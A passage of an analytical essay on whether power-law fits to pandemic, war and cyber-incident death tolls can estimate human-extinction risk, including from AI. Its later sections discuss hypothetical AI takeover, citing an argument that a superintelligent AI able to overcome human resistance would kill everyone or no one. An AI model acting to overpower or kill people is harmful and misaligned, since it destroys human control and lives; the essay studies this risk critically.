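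The mechanism is sound, but its result depends on how the growth rates are distributed. If they followed a normal distribution, the same argument would produce a lognormal. Exponential growth must also slow as an epidemic runs out of people to infect, which is the part of the curve that matters for extinction. Taleb and colleagues themselves think past intervals between pandemics are a poor guide to current risk, because global travel makes the largest outbreaks more likely.

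### Deaths per year instead of deaths per epidemic

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, avoided the upper limit by measuring each epidemic's intensity, which is its deaths divided by the world's population and by the epidemic's duration in years. Intensity has no fixed maximum, since an epidemic that killed everyone in six months would have twice the intensity of one that took a year.

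Their data cover 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, of which 182 have known death tolls and durations. They left out later epidemics because vaccines and treatments had changed how outbreaks end. A generalized Pareto distribution fitted the intensities over almost four orders of magnitude, with an α of 0.71. The number of new epidemics per year varied ninefold over the period, so they let that rate change with time and assumed stationarity only for the distribution of intensities.

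Marani and colleagues originally estimated that a pandemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would now occur about once in 400 years. The journal published *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023), and the corrected paper gives 879 years (95% confidence interval 730 to 1,081). The new estimates come from revised code that "corrects an error", according to the data page, *A Global Epidemics Dataset (1500-2020)* (2021), which does not describe the error. The fitted curve stayed the same. The estimated lifetime chance of a pandemic as intense as Covid-19 might have been without restrictions fell from 38% to 17%, but the summary at the top of the corrected paper still gives 38%.

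In *Statistics say large pandemics are more likely than we thought*, a Duke University press release about the study, Penn wrote that a pandemic capable of eliminating all human life was likely within 12,000 years, and noted that this calculation was not in the paper. It comes from a 2021 conference abstract, in which Marani and colleagues made the weaker claim that a pandemic that kills *most* of the world's population would recur in less than 12,000 years on average, assuming that a vaccine or treatment takes a year to arrive.

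That estimate requires a long extrapolation. The 1918 influenza, the most intense epidemic in Marani and colleagues' data, killed 5.7 people per thousand per year. Killing half of humanity in one year would take an intensity 88 times as high. Older epidemics might narrow the gap. By Cirillo and Taleb's figures, the Plague of Justinian killed 29% of humanity in 541 and 542, or almost 150 people per thousand per year. But estimates of its toll in their sources range from 25 to 100 million, and Marani and colleagues began their data in 1600 to avoid such unreliable death tolls.

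Marani and colleagues do not appear to have revised the 12,000-year figure since the correction. If the coding error changed it by the same factor as the 1918 estimate, the corrected figure would be about 26,000 years.

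## Whether the method carries over to AI and other new risks

Every estimate so far holds only if the future resembles the past, an assumption called stationarity. Humanity's very long survival of natural pandemics provides a separate check on the estimates for that risk, one that doesn't use death tolls.

### Natural risks and the survival record

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, asked how high the natural extinction risk could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the extinction rate is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^−μt. Humanity would have had only a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long at a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. The chance would have been one in ten at a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, so the true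 rate is probably below that too. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the 1-in-87,000 limit to 1 in 870,000.

These limits cover all natural causes together, including unknown ones, but they assume that the risks have stayed constant or fallen. They could also suffer from survivorship bias, since only a species that survived long enough to study its own fossils could do the calculation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled the development of science as a chance event and found that correcting for this bias changed the limits by less than a factor of two. If the natural risk had been high, the survivors would mostly have been those who developed science early, so their record of survival would be short. Humanity's record would be uninformative only if science always took a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years to develop, which the researchers consider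 implausible.

The survival record conflicts with some of the pandemic extrapolations. Corral's power law implies a pandemic that kills nearly everyone about every 1,200 years. If one in ten of these had caused extinction, humanity would have had about a 1 in 17 million chance of surviving 200,000 years. Under his lognormal distribution, the chance would have been 48%. Either the power law stops holding before death tolls reach the whole population, or epidemics since 1485 are a poor guide to prehistory, when people lived in small, scattered groups, or both. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat a natural disease that modern technology helps to spread as a borderline case for their limits.

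### Weapons that did not exist before

Humanity's long survival can't be used to set an upper bound on the risk from weapons our ancestors never faced, and past wars are an imperfect guide to that risk. The Paraguayan War of 1864–1870 may have killed more than half of Paraguay's people, but it is hard to imagine any war of that period growing until it threatened all of humanity. Nuclear and biological weapons may have removed this physical limit on the size of wars, and autonomous weapons controlled by AI could do the same. If so, a curve fitted to two centuries of wars combines wars from before and after its removal. A bend in the old data, such as the one Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky reported, could then reflect a limit that no longer exists.

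Knowing that a new technology makes higher death tolls possible doesn't tell us how likely those tolls are. Nuclear weapons may have made the largest wars potentially deadlier but also rarer, because they give governments a strong reason to avoid a major war. The historical record contains too few of these wars for us to detect even a halving in their rate, so we can't use it to determine the net effect.

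Millett and Snyder-Beattie concede that their historical models leave out the main source of future risk, technology that makes advanced biological weapons easier to build. They used the models anyway because they thought qualitative arguments, the alternative, would be far more contentious. They call their estimates conservative but also say that better vaccines, diagnostics and surveillance could reduce the risk by many orders of magnitude, so the true risk could be higher or lower than they estimate.

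Even their historical rates needed adjusting by hand. They counted 18 cases of actual or possible biological warfare in 85 years, or about 20% a year, then halved this rate because many occurred during great-power wars, which are infrequent. Most also predate the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons.

### What there is to fit for AI

AI has no series of death tolls to extrapolate from. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds "no historical precedents or even close analogies" from which to estimate the risk. Researchers keep large databases of AI incidents, but these mostly classify or rate the harm instead of counting deaths.

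In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected news reports in several languages about AI incidents, grouped reports of the same event, and labeled each incident by features such as the type and level of risk. The MIT AI Incident Tracker gives more detail on harm. The version described in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) rates about 1,500 incidents for ten types of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy. But a one-step increase in these severity ratings doesn't correspond to any fixed multiple of deaths.

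Most of the recorded incidents are also mild. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports that 96% of incidents with autonomous vehicles were negligible or minor, and that only three between 2014 and 2025 were "substantial". One of the three involved the navigation app Waze during a wildfire.

The nearest thing to a proper tail fit concerns cyber insurance. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, took claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 incidents that had each hit at least two organisations. They measured size by the number of victims. A power law with an α of 0.74 passed the goodness-of-fit test, but a lognormal fitted slightly better and the data could not separate the two. (Their equation for how quickly larger events become rarer uses the density exponent, 1.74, by mistake, although the result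 they give is the right one for 0.74.)

Extrapolation from the claims data suggests that an event a hundred times the size of the largest one recorded would occur about once in 206 years and cost around $200 billion. The 206-year estimate is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 621 years across resampled data sets. Two natural disasters in the past twenty years cost more than $200 billion, so an event of this size is far from a threat to humanity. Estimating the risk of mass death would also require a curve relating financial losses to deaths, and no one has the data for it. The claims also cover all kinds of cyber incidents, whether or not AI played a part.

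*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) extrapolates from AI incidents to extinction. It uses the frequency of "critical" incidents and several possible distributions for their size to estimate a chance of between 0 and 0.104% that current AI systems would kill eight billion people over fifty years. The summary describes the fit as "tenuous and poor". It also gives a geometric mean of 0.139%, which is above the stated maximum, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

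### Capabilities that change faster than the record grows

Better incident data would not solve the problem. Estimating an α of 0.5 to within 0.05 takes about 100 events above the threshold. The record of wars took nearly two centuries to reach that number. AI companies often replace their leading models within a year, so 100 deadly AI incidents would probably involve many generations of systems with different abilities, uses and safeguards. The fitted α would describe a mixture of past systems, and there would be little reason to expect it to hold for the next one.

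The cyber data are already an example, since the claims end in 2024 and Henderson and colleagues published their analysis in September 2026. That same month, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that models were becoming superhuman in many of their capabilities and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". Altman has a commercial interest in describing the models this way, but there is other evidence that the risk depends on capability. Murray, Quarks and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). For seven of the nine, they estimated that the AI systems of the time already raised the expected damage, and that systems able to complete every task in two standard tests would raise it a good deal further.

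A model can allow for such change by letting its parameters vary, as Marani and colleagues did with the rate of epidemics. But without data on deaths from AI, the parameters have to come from another source. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) suggests borrowing a distribution from a similar activity without AI, such as mechanical picking in a warehouse, and adding a small probability ε of an extreme failure. The size of that failure follows a generalized Pareto distribution. Experts can choose both ε and the shape parameter ξ, and the part of the curve relevant to extinction is then based on their opinion.

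### Whether AI could kill everyone without killing a tenth first

Vasco Grilo applied the α from wars to AI in a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. Michael Dickens (2024) had called AI the most important source of existential risk in *Where I Am Donating in 2024*. In the comments, Dickens gave a rough 30% chance that AI causes extinction and perhaps a 20% chance that superintelligent AI arrives within ten years. Grilo multiplied the two to get a 6% chance of extinction in that time.

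Grilo then worked out what Dickens's 6% chance of extinction implied for smaller catastrophes, using an exponent of 1.60, the mean from published fits to battle deaths. With that exponent, losing at least a tenth of humanity is about 40 times (10^1.60) as likely as losing everyone. The 6% would therefore imply a 239% chance of losing at least a tenth, which is impossible, so Grilo concluded that 6% was far too high.

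But 1.60 is the density exponent. The tail exponent α is 0.60, and the calculation changes completely:

With 1.60: 6% × 39.8 = 239%

With 0.60: 6% × 3.98 = 24%

Published fits of α range from 0.35 to 0.74, which gives between a 13% and a 33% chance per decade of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of the population. The power law therefore doesn't rule out Dickens's estimate, but the implied 24% chance is still alarming, since it is about twelve times the historical rate. According to *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, such catastrophes have occurred about once in five centuries, or with a 2% chance per decade.

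The corrected figure also leaves an 18% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity but not everyone, which conflicts with Dickens's estimate of roughly 1 in 1,000 for a partial catastrophe. Dickens answered that a power law doesn't fit this risk, because superintelligent AI would probably kill either everyone or no one. An AI that could overcome all human resistance would have little reason to stop after killing a tenth of humanity, and people might stop a weaker one early.

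This position is coherent, because the chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity can't be lower than the chance of losing everyone, but probability theory doesn't require it to be much higher. Grilo replied that tails usually fall faster than a power law, and put the chance of extinction in the next ten years below one in a million.

Forecasters seem to expect something closer to the war curve. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median expert gave AI a 12% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period and a 3% chance of causing extinction. An α of 0.60 would give the same ratio of four. For superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, the figures were 2% and 0.4%, which corresponds to an α of 0.70. The match with the war curve may be a coincidence, and these forecasts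 are judgments too, but they suggest that most participants did not share Dickens's all-or-nothing view.

The physicist Didier Sornette uses the term "dragon kings" for extreme events that are produced by a different mechanism from smaller ones and so don't fit the same distribution. One of his examples is Paris, which is much larger than a power law fitted to the other French cities would predict. If an AI takeover would be a dragon king, we can learn almost nothing about its probability from the sizes of ordinary AI incidents, and a long run of mild incidents is not reassuring. But the incident record also can't refute the claim that a takeover would be a dragon king. The case for that claim has to come from an argument about how a takeover would happen.

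An experiment on AI errors shows how extrapolating from mild cases can fail. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) gave 10,000 questions to each of 21 language models and scored the severity of their errors on a scale up to 4. A pure power law was not the best fit for any model's errors. Wang then used errors on easy questions to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The prediction was too low for 17 models and too high for none.

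The main reason was that hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity, while the slope of the distribution barely changed. This was a failure of stationarity more than a dragon king. However, the severe errors did differ in kind, since 39% of them were fabrications, while most mild errors were mistakes in retrieving facts. The scale measures how wrong an answer is, not how much harm it causes, so the experiment is only an analogy for catastrophes.

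### The case for using the method anyway

Freitas-Groff argues that comparisons with past events offer a "non-speculative" case for concern about AI, and that good forecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it. That base rate depends heavily on which comparison is used. Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance that artificial general intelligence causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and they rise as more weight is given to what humans have done to other species. Choosing the comparison is a judgment, so "non-speculative" is too strong, but the exercise shows which assumptions lead to a high or low estimate.

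A rough estimate can be enough for some decisions. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing events that kill at least five billion people. They list several ways to estimate the risk, including power-law extrapolations, near-misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, and trends such as progress in AI. Their argument often requires only that the risk be above some low value, so it can hold even if the estimate is far off.

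Wars alone may pass that test. The chance of a war that kills five billion people is between about 0.08% and 1% per decade, depending on which of Cederman's two slopes one uses. Even the lower figure amounts to nearly four million expected deaths per decade. Shulman and Thornley's total for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war is higher, at about 1.85% per decade, but it comes from published judgments, not a fitted curve. AI accounts for more than half of that total, and they call the AI estimates the most speculative.

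Surveys can account for new technology, but there is no record to check the answers against. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Asking AI systems the same question adds little. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) did so with 241 models and warns that their answers probably repeat published polls.

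Scenario models such as Murray and colleagues' break a risk into the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. Critics can dispute one input at a time, and the inputs can change as AI improves. But human experts, or language models standing in for them, still have to estimate how AI affects each input. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.
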